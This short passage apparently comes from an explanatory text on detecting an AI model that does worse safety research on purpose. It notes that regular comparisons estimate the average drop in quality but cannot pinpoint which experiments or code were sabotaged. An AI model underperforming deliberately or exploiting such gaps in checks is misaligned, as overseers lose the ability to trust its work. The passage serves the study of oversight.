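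Developers can run such comparisons regularly and include the kinds of work they most depend on. The comparisons estimate how much worse the work is on average, but they do not identify which experiments or pieces of code the model did badly. People who have already relied on the model's safety research would therefore still have to check it item by item.
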